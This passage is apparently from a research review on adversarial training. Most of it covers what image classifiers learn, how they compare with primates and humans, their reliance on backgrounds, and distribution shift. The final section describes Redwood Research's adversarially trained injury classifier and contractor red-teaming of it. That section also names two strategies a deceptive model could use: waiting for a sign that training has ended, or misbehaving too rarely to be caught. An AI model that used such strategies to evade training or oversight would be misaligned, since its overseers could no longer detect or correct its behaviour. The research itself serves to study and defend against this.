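Gavrikov and colleagues also checked whether networks and people make mistakes on the same images. This measure, called error consistency, is zero if the overlap is no greater than chance and one if it is perfect. Adversarial training raised it from 0.18 to 0.24 for ResNet-50. However, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, show that a difference in accuracy limits how high the measure can go:

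error consistency ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

where d is the difference in accuracy between the two observers. On edge drawings, people were right 87% of the time and the adversarially trained network 26%, so d is about 0.61 and the measure cannot exceed about 0.11. A rise in error consistency may therefore partly reflect accuracy moving closer to the human level.

### Robustness as a prior on representations

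*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) proposed using adversarial training to improve a network's features, whether or not anyone intends to attack it. A prior here is a preference for some features over others that designers build in. Convolutional layers, for example, build in a preference for treating an object the same way wherever it appears. In adversarial training, designers set the prior by choosing the perturbation set, which is the range of input changes the network is trained to withstand. Choosing changes that people ignore should push the network towards the features people use.

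To test this, Engstrom and colleagues inverted the representations of standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They started from one image and searched for changes that gave it nearly the same representation as a target photograph, as Ilyas and colleagues did to build their robust dataset. If the representation captured what people see, any image that matched it should look like the target.

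With a standard network, the search usually ended at an image whose representation nearly matched the target's but which still looked like the starting photograph, as in the non-robust dataset. With an adversarially trained network, searches from different starting images ended at images that resembled the target. This also worked for photographs from classes absent from the training data, which suggests that the features are useful beyond the labels the network had learned.

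A robust network is trained to resist small changes, so the search may have had to make larger ones. To examine this, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from the starting image. With the standard network, the search could match the target's representation closely within a small distance, but with the robust network it could not get close until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. Even within tighter limits, the search on the robust network added visible traces of the target. Training against small perturbations had therefore changed how the network represented images far outside the perturbation set, which is further evidence that it does more than correct errors on perturbed images.

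They also altered images to raise a single number in the representation as far as possible. In the robust network, this produced recognisable patterns. Each number produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images, and that pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the number most strongly. In the standard network, the results usually looked meaningless. This supports the idea that adversarial training makes vision networks easier to interpret.

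Standard networks retain information about what people see in an image. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion* (2021) describes a more powerful inversion method that reconstructs photographs well from a network's outputs, and attributes earlier failures to weak methods rather than missing information. The matched pairs show instead that many images that look quite different from the target can share its representation in a standard network. Adversarial training makes such images harder to find near an ordinary photograph.

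A model metamer is an artificial image that produces the same response in a network as a natural image does. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify metamers. People recognised those of adversarially trained networks more easily than those of standard ones. When people failed to recognise a network's metamers, other networks tended to fail too, so some of what each network ignores seems to be specific to that network.

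Accuracy under attack does not measure these changes well. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits against three kinds of one-step attack. The network that lost the least accuracy under the attack it was trained against also had the representations that moved the most under attack. This is partly because that attack was weaker than the others at the same nominal ε.

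### Whether robust networks converge

If adversarial training strongly constrains which features a network can use, networks with different architectures should learn similar features. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) concluded in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* that they do.

They first had to deal with a flaw in the usual measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment. To compute it, researchers show the same images to two networks and put the activations in two tables, A and B, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. They shift each column to have mean zero and calculate

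CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / ( ‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. If each network has only one neuron, it is simply the square of the correlation between them.

In *a better index of similarity*, a blog post about the work, Jones imagines one network with a neuron for cats' ears and another with a neuron for cats' tails. Ears and tails usually appear in the same pictures. If the neurons have a correlation of 0.9, their similarity is 0.81, even though they detect different things.

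Inversion can separate the two features. If we adjust a photograph of a toucan until the tail network represents it as it would a cat, we get a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat's ears, because adding ears wouldn't change that network's representation. The tail neuron responds to this picture but the ear neuron doesn't. Jones and colleagues made many such images for each network and measured similarity on them.

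Across nine standard architectures, similarity averaged 0.67 on ordinary photographs but was much lower on inverted ones. Similarity rose as the networks became more robust. A robust network was also more similar to standard networks, though the overlap was one-sided. This overlap would make sense if standard networks used robust features along with many others, as Ilyas and colleagues had argued. Jones and colleagues suggest that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, in which case studying one closely could reveal much about the others.

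Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) had independently developed the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, and found that adversarial training made different architectures much more alike on CIFAR-10. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) extended the claim to different learning methods, including contrastive learning without labels, in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*. Much of their evidence comes from comparing layers within each network and comparing clean images with attacked ones. That evidence shows that adversarial training has a similar effect under each method, but not that the resulting features are the same.

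Later work has narrowed the claim of convergence. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared networks' answers as well as their representations. They found that more robust networks agreed with each other more often on inverted images but less often on ordinary photographs.

Klabunde and colleagues first checked whether the original measure had been misleading. On ImageNet, three other measures also showed that representations became more similar as robustness increased. But on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant increase in similarity for ordinary images. For inverted images, similarity increased on every dataset.

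On the full ImageNet, the networks thus had similar representations but gave different answers. By three of the four measures, two networks' representations were more alike for photographs on which they disagreed than for those on which they agreed, so the disagreement did not come from a few photographs that they represented differently.

This left the final layer, which turns the representation into an answer. In each robust network, Klabunde and colleagues replaced this layer with a new linear one and trained only the new layer on ordinary photographs. Most pairs of these networks then agreed more often than pairs of the original robust networks or pairs of standard networks. The new layers were somewhat less accurate, which would normally lower agreement because networks can make different mistakes. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original final layers don't converge because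 the earlier layers settle too late in training.

Two networks can therefore extract similar features but use them differently. This matters when trying to change what a model relies on, because the final layer may give a feature a large weight or almost none. Studying one robust network might still let researchers identify which features other networks have extracted, but not reliably predict how those networks will classify a given photograph.

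### Comparison with monkeys and people

Even if networks converged completely, the features they share might not be human ones. Networks trained on the same photographs and labels, against the same kind of adversary, might all learn features that no animal uses. Qian and colleagues tested this by comparing networks with recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques.

Qian and colleagues measure how similarly two observers rank individual images. With cars and boats, for example, they find the direction in each observer's neural activity that best separates the two classes. An image's position along that direction shows how car-like or boat-like it is to that observer. If two observers use similar features, the cars that look most like boats to one should also look most like boats to the other. The researchers calculate the correlation between the images' positions for the two observers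 within each class, then average it over all pairs of classes. Noisy recordings would make this correlation too low, so they divide it by a measure of how consistent each observer is with itself, which they get by splitting its neurons into two halves.

The monkeys viewed 3,200 images from eight classes, and the recordings covered about 100 neurons per animal in two areas called V4 and IT.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
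|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

The adversarially trained networks resembled one another more than the two monkeys did, but were no more similar to the monkeys than standard networks were. Their architectures differed, but their training procedures were similar, and this may explain some of their resemblance. With only two monkeys and nine robust networks, the small difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is not good evidence that adversarial training makes networks less like brains. But if robust features were largely those that primates use, adversarial training should have clearly increased the networks' similarity to the monkeys.

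On other measures, adversarially trained networks do resemble human perception more closely. In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2026) studied how a network's representation changes as a video plays. Each frame gives one point, and the points form a path whose curvature is the average angle between successive steps. Earlier research had found that natural videos follow a straighter path in human perception than in raw pixels. In standard image classifiers, the path was more curved than in the pixels, but in most adversarially trained ones it was straighter.

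The predictions of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 also varied less from frame to frame, even on videos unlike its training images. Training for other kinds of robustness, such as resistance to blur and noise, did not have this effect. Adversarial training also did not straighten the path in networks that predict the next frame or label every pixel, tasks for which a straight path would not help.

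A straight path and a human-like ranking of images are different properties. For example, a network's representation can change smoothly as a car drives past but still place the car closer to boats than a person would.

The most direct test uses people's judgements. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. One might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. An image generator trained on ImageNet made the pictures, so they contained object-like forms instead of noise. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten judging each image.

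Four robust networks were used to generate the images. On images designed to make it disagree with another network, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while a prediction based on the majority of the other viewers was right at least 85% of the time. Part of this gap follows from the design. Every choice agrees with exactly one of the two networks, so the four results have to average about 50%. The experiment could have shown that one network was much closer to people than the others, but it didn't. In a simulation where one network's answers did follow human judgement, that network scored over 85%.

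Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, provide better evidence. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. This also counts against strong convergence, although the images are ones robust networks tend to disagree about. The more robust networks agreed with people no more often than the less robust ones.

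Reznik and colleagues did not test standard networks on these images, so the gap does not show that adversarial training fails to help. In an earlier experiment by Tal Golan and colleagues, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, when a robust and a standard network disagreed, people mostly agreed with the robust one. Reznik and colleagues also cite work in which images designed with adversarially trained networks influenced the activity of monkeys' neurons more than images designed with standard networks did. They point out that this can happen even if networks and brains share only some features.

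The training objective helps to explain why the resemblance is partial. It rules out many features that people can't see, but it doesn't constrain where the boundary between lions and race cars lies at distances greater than ε from the training photographs. Two networks can satisfy the objective equally well and still place that boundary differently from each other and from a person. Robust features are therefore more likely than non-robust ones to be visible to people, but they aren't necessarily the ones people use to identify an object.

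A network's preference for shape also doesn't show which parts of a picture it uses. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), networks learned from images modelled on how human vision develops. They had a stronger shape bias than an adversarially trained network, whose bias was well below the human range. Their representations grouped pictures by abstract shape, while those of the standard and adversarially trained networks grouped them mainly by scene. An adversarially trained network may therefore still depend heavily on an object's surroundings. Researchers can test this more directly by changing the background.

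## Image backgrounds: when adversarial training increases reliance on the wrong feature

Small pixel changes can't remove an image's background, and adversarial training may even make a model rely on it more by penalising competing features, such as faint cues from a cow on grass. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks usually rely on backgrounds more than standard ones do. They also proposed a theory in which whether this happens depends on the norm that limits the adversary.

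### A regression model with core and spurious features

The theory concerns linear regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. The input X is a list of features with a joint normal distribution, and the correct answer is

Y = θ°·X + W

where W is random noise with variance s². The true weights θ° are zero for every spurious feature. Spurious features correlate with the core ones, but they add no information once the core features are known.

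A model with weights θ predicts θ·X. Given unlimited data, standard training finds θ° and puts no weight on the spurious features, so any weight on them comes from the adversary. In the cow-on-grass case, by contrast, standard training already produces the wrong rule.

The adversarial loss is

L(θ) = E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (Y − θ·(X + δ))² ]

The inner maximum has an exact solution, much like the margin formula for linear classifiers. The adversary can push the prediction further from the answer by ε times the dual norm of the weights, so the size of the error grows from |Y − θ·X| to |Y − θ·X| + ε‖θ‖*. Squaring this and averaging over the data gives

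L(θ) = σ² + 2cεσ‖θ‖* + ε²‖θ‖*²

Here σ² is the model's ordinary squared error, which equals (θ − θ°)ᵀΣ(θ − θ°) + s², where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The constant c is √(2/π), about 0.8, which is the ratio of the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero to its standard deviation. Moayeri and colleagues also prove that the loss is convex in θ, so a computer can reliably find its minimum.

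### Why the norm matters

The first term of the loss favours the true weights, and the other two favour weights with a small dual norm. Take one core and one spurious feature. Moving from weights of (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) changes the dual norm as follows:

- from 1 to 0.5 under an ℓ1 attack, where the dual norm is the largest weight
- from 1 to 0.71 under an ℓ2 attack, where it is the straight-line length of the weights
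- not at all under an ℓ∞ attack, where it is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases

Spreading the weight therefore reduces the penalty under ℓ1 and ℓ2. Whether this is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how closely the two features are correlated. Suppose both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and ε is 0.5. The formula then gives these losses:

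| Weights (core, spurious) | No attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| (0.5, 0.17), spurious feature three times as large | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Under ℓ2, weights of (0.7, 0.2) give an even lower loss of 0.27, so the best compromise relies mostly, but not entirely, on the core feature.

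Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a game. If the model uses only the core feature, the adversary can use its whole budget on that feature. If the model uses both the core and spurious features, an ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary has to divide its budget between them or leave one unchanged. An ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature by ε at once, so it can attack the spurious feature without weakening its attack on the core feature.

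The last row shows the exception, where the spurious feature is three times as large. A weight a third of the size then has the same effect on the prediction, so changing the feature by ε moves the prediction by only a third as much. Training against an ℓ∞ adversary therefore makes the spurious feature worth using.

Simulations with two core and three spurious features followed this pattern. Moayeri and colleagues measured the share of the squared weights that fell on spurious features. The share rose with ε under ℓ1 and ℓ2, but under ℓ∞ it rose only when they scaled up the spurious features enough. A very strong ℓ1 adversary made all the weights equal, because only the largest weight counts towards the penalty. The share was then 60%, since three of the five features were spurious.

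Another experiment simulated a distribution shift by adding random noise to the relationship between the core and spurious features. The shift raised the loss of a model trained on all five features more than that of a model restricted to the core features, even in cases where the five-feature model had been better before the shift.

In this regression model, changing a core feature changes the correct answer, but the adversarial loss still uses the old answer as the target. The loss therefore penalizes the true rule for responding to the core feature. This is a milder form of the problem Tramèr and colleagues found with digits, and here it appears at any ε above zero.

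The theory has other limits. It assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is more realistic for backgrounds than for an object's colour. It also describes the minimum of the average loss over unlimited data, not what training on a finite sample would find.

### Tests on twenty robust networks

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty publicly available networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Half were ResNet-18s and half were ResNet-50s. Each architecture had five versions trained against ℓ2 changes, with ε from 0.25 to 5, and five against ℓ∞ changes, with ε from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

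ImageNet-9 tests how much a model relies on backgrounds. It groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and pastes each object onto a new background. In one version, the background comes from another picture of the same class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In a second version, it comes from a picture of any class. The background gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between the two. Since both versions contain pasted objects, the gap measures the effect of a misleading background rather than the effect of pasting.

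Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger background gap than the standard network with the same architecture, and so did five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 limit lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds stopped matching, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. (These are relative losses. A network with 80% accuracy on matching backgrounds would fall to about 65% in the first case and 72% in the second.)

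Waterbirds is a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto landscapes, and the task is to tell land birds from water birds. The background matches the bird's habitat in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. The gap in accuracy between matching and mismatched pictures was larger than the standard network's for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. On both datasets, the gap grew almost steadily with ε.

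Another test added noise to either the object or its background and compared the drops in accuracy. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On a version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, only ℓ2 training had this effect. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that scale explains the difference. Making one class's typical background look like another's takes a large change when there are ten very different classes, but a small change may be enough when there are 1,000. Backgrounds would then be large-scale features only in the ten-class task, where the theory predicts that ℓ∞ training will increase reliance on them. They did not measure the scale of the backgrounds, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

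Tests on 21 more networks, 15 of them adversarially trained, gave similar results overall. On ImageNet-9, a wide ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 limit had a background gap 50% larger than the standard version's. But in some cases ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on the background. The regression theory can explain why an ℓ∞-trained model would ignore a spurious feature, but not why it would use that feature less than a standard model does.

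### How much lower accuracy explains

Adversarially trained networks have lower clean accuracy, which complicates every comparison above. On ImageNet, the standard ResNet-50 had 75.8% clean accuracy and the version with the 18.9% loss had 56.1%. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites a finding from the work that introduced ImageNet-9 that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. A robust network might therefore have a larger background gap simply because it is worse at recognising objects, whatever the reason.

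ℓ2 training widened the gap in 19 of 20 comparisons on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, while ℓ∞ training widened it in 11 of 20. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks come in pairs with similar clean accuracy (56.1% and 54.5% for the most robust ResNet-50s, for example), so both norms should have widened the gap about equally often if lower accuracy were the whole explanation. The difference between the norms is the study's best evidence that the adversary's norm matters, as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show how much of the ℓ2 effect comes from lost accuracy.

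The Waterbirds result has another weakness. To keep the networks robust, Moayeri and colleagues froze all the layers trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on the birds, without adversarial examples. The experiment therefore shows which robust features a standard linear classifier uses when the background predicts the label. If those features capture less of the fine detail that separates one bird from another, the final layer is more likely to rely on the background. Adversarial training of the whole network on Waterbirds might give a different result.

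Moayeri and colleagues also compared two sets of photographs that differ from ImageNet in other ways. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur, which degrade both the object and the background but preserve the correlation between them. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, which changed the usual backgrounds, angles and viewpoints. Because the networks differed in their accuracy on ImageNet, the researchers divided each network's accuracy on the new images by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was about the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower for the robust ones. They conclude that adversarial training hurts only when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

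However, dividing by clean accuracy is a fair correction only if standard networks with different clean accuracies all have the same ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to clean accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that, for standard models, ObjectNet accuracy plotted against ImageNet accuracy follows a straight line when both are converted to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If a shift lowers every standard network's log-odds by 2, a network with 76% accuracy falls to 30%, and one with 56% falls to 15%. Their ratios are 0.39 and 0.26, although neither network has an unusual weakness. The lower ratios on ObjectNet could therefore come partly or wholly from lower clean accuracy. ObjectNet changes viewpoint and rotation as well as background, so it also can't isolate the background's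 effect.

The ImageNet-9 results and the comparison between norms are better evidence. Together they make it likely that ℓ2 adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, but the evidence for ℓ∞ training is mixed.

### A colour cue that helps under attack

Adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on a spurious feature only if using that feature makes the network more robust. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by adding a colour cue to CIFAR-10. They made most pictures from five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and gave the remaining pictures the opposite tint. Each tint was made by raising the red or green channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most strongly biased version, the tint matched the class group in 95% of pictures.

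They trained ResNet-18s on these pictures without an adversary and tested them on new pictures with the same bias. A stronger correlation raised clean accuracy, as expected, because the tint rules out half the classes. It raised accuracy under attack even more, by up to four times as much. A cue based on brightness produced the same pattern.

The size of the tint probably explains this. A shift of 0.25 is about eight times the usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, so a typical attack can alter the object's details but cannot turn a reddish picture into a greenish one. This makes the tint a robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues use the term.

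Moayeri and colleagues found a similar effect with backgrounds in networks that had already been adversarially trained. They trained some of these networks further on pictures with matching backgrounds and others on pictures with random backgrounds, then attacked each network on the kind of pictures it had just trained on. In nearly every case, matching backgrounds raised accuracy under attack more than they raised accuracy on unaltered pictures.

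These experiments are evidence against the common assumption that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious features and that removing the vulnerability will also remove the model's reliance on them. High robust accuracy on biased test data may be partly due to the bias.

### When perturbations reduce the bias

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) identifies conditions in which ℓ∞ perturbations instead make a classifier rely less on a spurious feature. Its theory covers classification with two features, each forming two normally distributed clusters. The core feature's cluster always matches the label, and the spurious feature's cluster matches it with probability ζ.

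The other important quantity is how separable each feature is, meaning how far apart its two clusters lie relative to their spread:

m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

where μ and −μ are the cluster centres and Σ is the covariance within a cluster. A larger m makes the feature easier to classify with.

Wang and colleagues studied a simplified, two-stage form of adversarial training. First they fit a linear classifier to the original data and used it to perturb every example once. Then they fit a second classifier to the perturbed data and tested it on unaltered examples in which the spurious feature predicted the correct label only half the time. If the second classifier is more accurate than the first on this balanced test, the perturbations have reduced the harm done by the bias.

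A rough calculation shows why adversarial training can either increase or decrease reliance on the wrong feature. An ℓ∞ attack moves both features by ε against the label. The table gives each feature's average value in the direction of the label, before and after an attack with ε = 0.5, assuming both features have the same spread within each cluster.

| Case | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
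| Spurious feature right 70% of the time, equal separation | 1 → 0.5 | 0.4 → −0.1 |
| Right 95% of the time, spurious clusters twice as far apart | 1 → 0.5 | 1.8 → 1.3 |
| Right 95% of the time, core clusters twice as far apart | 2 → 1.5 | 0.9 → 0.4 |

Both features lose the same amount, so the one with the weaker average link to the label loses the larger share. In the first and last cases, the spurious feature loses the larger share, which makes the core feature relatively more useful to a classifier fitted to the perturbed data. In the middle case, the core feature loses the larger share, which favors the spurious one.

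This matches the pattern Wang and colleagues derived. When the bias is severe and the spurious feature is more separable than the core feature, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can lower balanced accuracy. When the bias is moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations raise balanced accuracy for a wide range of separations, and they can still raise it under a severe bias if the core feature is more separable. Wang and colleagues found no consistent gains with ℓ2 perturbations, which most weaken the feature that the first classifier weighted most heavily.

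The result agrees with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that scale matters under ℓ∞, and adds that ℓ∞ training can reduce the bias. This might explain why some of the ℓ∞ ImageNet networks relied less on backgrounds than standard ones. But the evidence so far consists of theory and experiments with linear classifiers on two-dimensional artificial data. The main theoretical calculations also limited perturbations to 0.01, which is very small compared with the cluster centres' distances from zero, 0.5 to 3. In the experiments, ordinary adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, gave the same pattern as the two-stage version.

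Applying the theory to photographs would require measuring how separable the bird and the background are, which Wang and colleagues say remains difficult. The relevant separability would also depend on the network, since a network can easily use a bird's outline to classify an image only after its earlier layers have extracted that outline.

This is a problem for the safety argument. Spurious features are a concern mainly when they are easier to learn than the intended ones and nearly always agree with the label. In the theory, adversarial training with either norm can make the bias worse in this case.

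### Natural distribution shifts

Backgrounds are only one of the things that change between datasets. Taori and colleagues asked more broadly whether any method of making image classifiers robust helps with new photographs that nobody has altered. To separate robustness from accuracy, they fitted a curve β to standard models, giving the accuracy on the new photographs that a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. A model's effective robustness is how far it exceeds that prediction:

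ρ = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on the original test set)

A method can raise ρ and still make a model less accurate on the new photographs, if it lowers ordinary accuracy enough. They therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new photographs when the method is applied to a given model. A useful method should raise both ρ and relative robustness.

Few methods improved effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as ImageNet's original one, effective robustness was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Only training on much more data helped with several kinds of shift, and its gains were small and inconsistent.

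Adversarially trained models did have an advantage on two kinds of images. One test used neighbouring video frames, which look almost the same to people, and counted a model as right only if it classified the worst frame correctly. On the two video datasets, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points. But the relative robustness of adversarially trained ResNet-50s was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so a standard network still did better on the worst frames.

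The other was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model with an added denoising step scored 22.7 points above its predicted accuracy and 5.7 points above its standard counterpart. Paintings and sculptures change an object's texture but keep its shape, so this result fits the finding that adversarial training makes networks depend more on shape.

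These exceptions suggest that adversarial training helps when a shift resembles the adversary's changes, or damages features that the network learned to ignore during that training. The gains that Mouton and colleagues found on blurred and noisy medical images also fit this description. None of these shifts requires the network to stop relying on a visible feature that used to predict the label.

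Resistance to attack also weakens when the data change. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 robust models on corrupted images and images from other sources. On average, accuracy under attack fell by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks and by 27 points for ImageNet models. One of the best CIFAR-10 models dropped from 70.7% to 44.4%. The more robust a model was on the original data, the more robustness it tended to lose.

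For most shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted data was linearly related to robust accuracy on the original data. If this trend continued, existing methods would bring an ImageNet model to only about 43% robust accuracy on shifted data, even if it had perfect robust accuracy on the original data. For fog, ten more points of robust accuracy on ordinary images added about one point on foggy ones.

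Models trained against other attacks, such as colour changes, spatial distortions or several attacks at once, did little better under these shifts than their accuracy on the original data predicted. By contrast, CARD-Deck, a leading method for handling corrupted images, reached 83.5% clean accuracy on the shifted CIFAR-10 data but almost no robust accuracy. So in these models, robustness to an adversary and robustness to new data are largely separate properties.

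### Matching the adversary to the shift

If ordinary perturbations don't resemble the shifts that matter, researchers can give the adversary a different set of changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces norm-bounded perturbations with a generative model that has learned a kind of natural variation. The adversary searches for the worst change this model can produce. Researchers can reuse the same model with new datasets and combine several models. They can thus choose which features the adversary may reverse, but they still have to know which variation to expect.

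Rajput (2026) proves in *The Matching Principle* that, for a linear model, if the training penalty misses a direction in which inputs will later vary, strengthening the penalty cannot remove the resulting error. The theorem covers only changes that don't affect the label and excludes shifts in spurious correlations, but adversarial training has a similar gap when the adversary cannot replace the background.

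The kind of alteration also matters in experiments like those of Ilyas and colleagues, where a network learns from altered pictures labelled with the wrong class. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) compares ordinary, norm-bounded adversarial perturbations with changes that also have to look realistic. On Waterbirds, networks that learned from ordinary perturbations focused heavily on the background. Those that learned from realistic changes focused more on the bird, and their accuracy on the group of pictures they classified worst was 12% higher than with standard training. This suggests that realistic changes carry more information about core features than ordinary perturbations do, although the method is not adversarial training, because the labels change with the pictures.

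### Generative classifiers as an alternative

Another way to change what a model relies on is to replace the objective and do without an adversary. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained models to predict the input from the label instead of the label from the input. To classify a picture x, such a model estimates how probable the picture would be under each label y and applies Bayes' rule:

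p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

The image classifiers were diffusion models. Each model tries to denoise the picture once for each possible label, repeats this with different noise, and chooses the label with the smallest error. The text classifier was a language model that is given the label first and then predicts the words.

An ordinary classifier can fit most Waterbirds pictures from the background alone. Once it does so confidently, the loss on those pictures is close to zero, so training on them teaches the model little about the bird. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, so it must learn about both the bird and the background. It can then give more weight to whichever feature agrees with the label more consistently.

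The table compares standard training with generative classifiers. The shifted test measures accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For Camelyon, a set of tissue slides, it instead measures accuracy on slides from a new hospital. All the models started from random weights.

| Dataset | Standard: original data | Standard: shifted test | Generative: original data | Generative: shifted test |
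|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour in portraits) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better than ordinary classifiers on every shifted test. They also beat three methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features without information about what the spurious feature was, though on CelebA they beat the best of these by only half a percentage point. The gain was largest on Waterbirds, but there the generative classifier followed the same trend as ordinary classifiers, in which higher accuracy on the original data goes with higher accuracy on the shifted test. On CelebA and CivilComments, generative classifiers did better on the shifted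 test than ordinary classifiers with the same accuracy on the original data, which is stronger evidence of a different inductive bias.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues trained a text model of the same size to predict the words and then the label. On the group each model classified least accurately, its accuracy was 35.4%, no better than the 35.7% of a model that predicted only the label, while the generative classifier reached 61.4%. Learning to model text is therefore not enough unless the model predicts the text from the label. Larger image classifiers did no better on Waterbirds, so size does not explain the difference.

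A simpler experiment, on artificial data, shows when the approach fails. The data had a core feature, a spurious feature that was right 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. When the core feature varied little within each class, a linear generative classifier needed as few as 16 examples to put almost no weight on the spurious feature, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the core feature's standard deviation was four times as large, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both the original and the shifted data. The generative classifier is biased towards features that vary little within a class, which need not be the ones its designers intended.

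Li and colleagues did not compare generative classifiers with adversarially trained ones on these datasets. They also say that classifying with diffusion models takes an impractical amount of computation, because the model has to process every picture many times for each possible label.

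## A classifier trained to catch injuries in text

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a text classifier for a system that continued fan fiction one sentence at a time. The classifier had to block every sentence in which someone got hurt. The team paid people to attack it with anything they could write, whereas the adversaries in the image experiments could make only the changes that researchers had chosen in advance.

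### A stand-in for catastrophe

The researchers chose injuries arbitrarily, as a simple substitute for something that an AI system must never do, even once. They assumed that people can recognise such a failure but can't check every output. A company might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions after release. Injuries in stories fit this description because most readers can spot them and no program can reliably check for them.

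The system starts with a three-sentence prompt. A language model trained on fan fiction generates a fourth sentence, and the classifier, which has 304 million parameters, scores how likely the new sentence is to add or worsen an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the language model generates another sentence, up to 100 times.

The team measured the classifier's failures on ordinary stories and on text written to fool it. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan (2022) asked how to weigh the two. Ziegler loosely linked them to two strategies open to a deceptive model, the kind Barnes worried about. The model could wait for a clear sign that training was over before misbehaving, which is the kind of failure that text written to fool the classifier tests for. It could also misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably miss it, and ordinary text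 tests for this.

### Three kinds of attack

The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled story snippets. In the first round of attacks, contractors wrote their own prompts and continuations on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they thought it contained an injury. Other contractors then labelled the snippet, and "unsure" labels counted as injuries in training.

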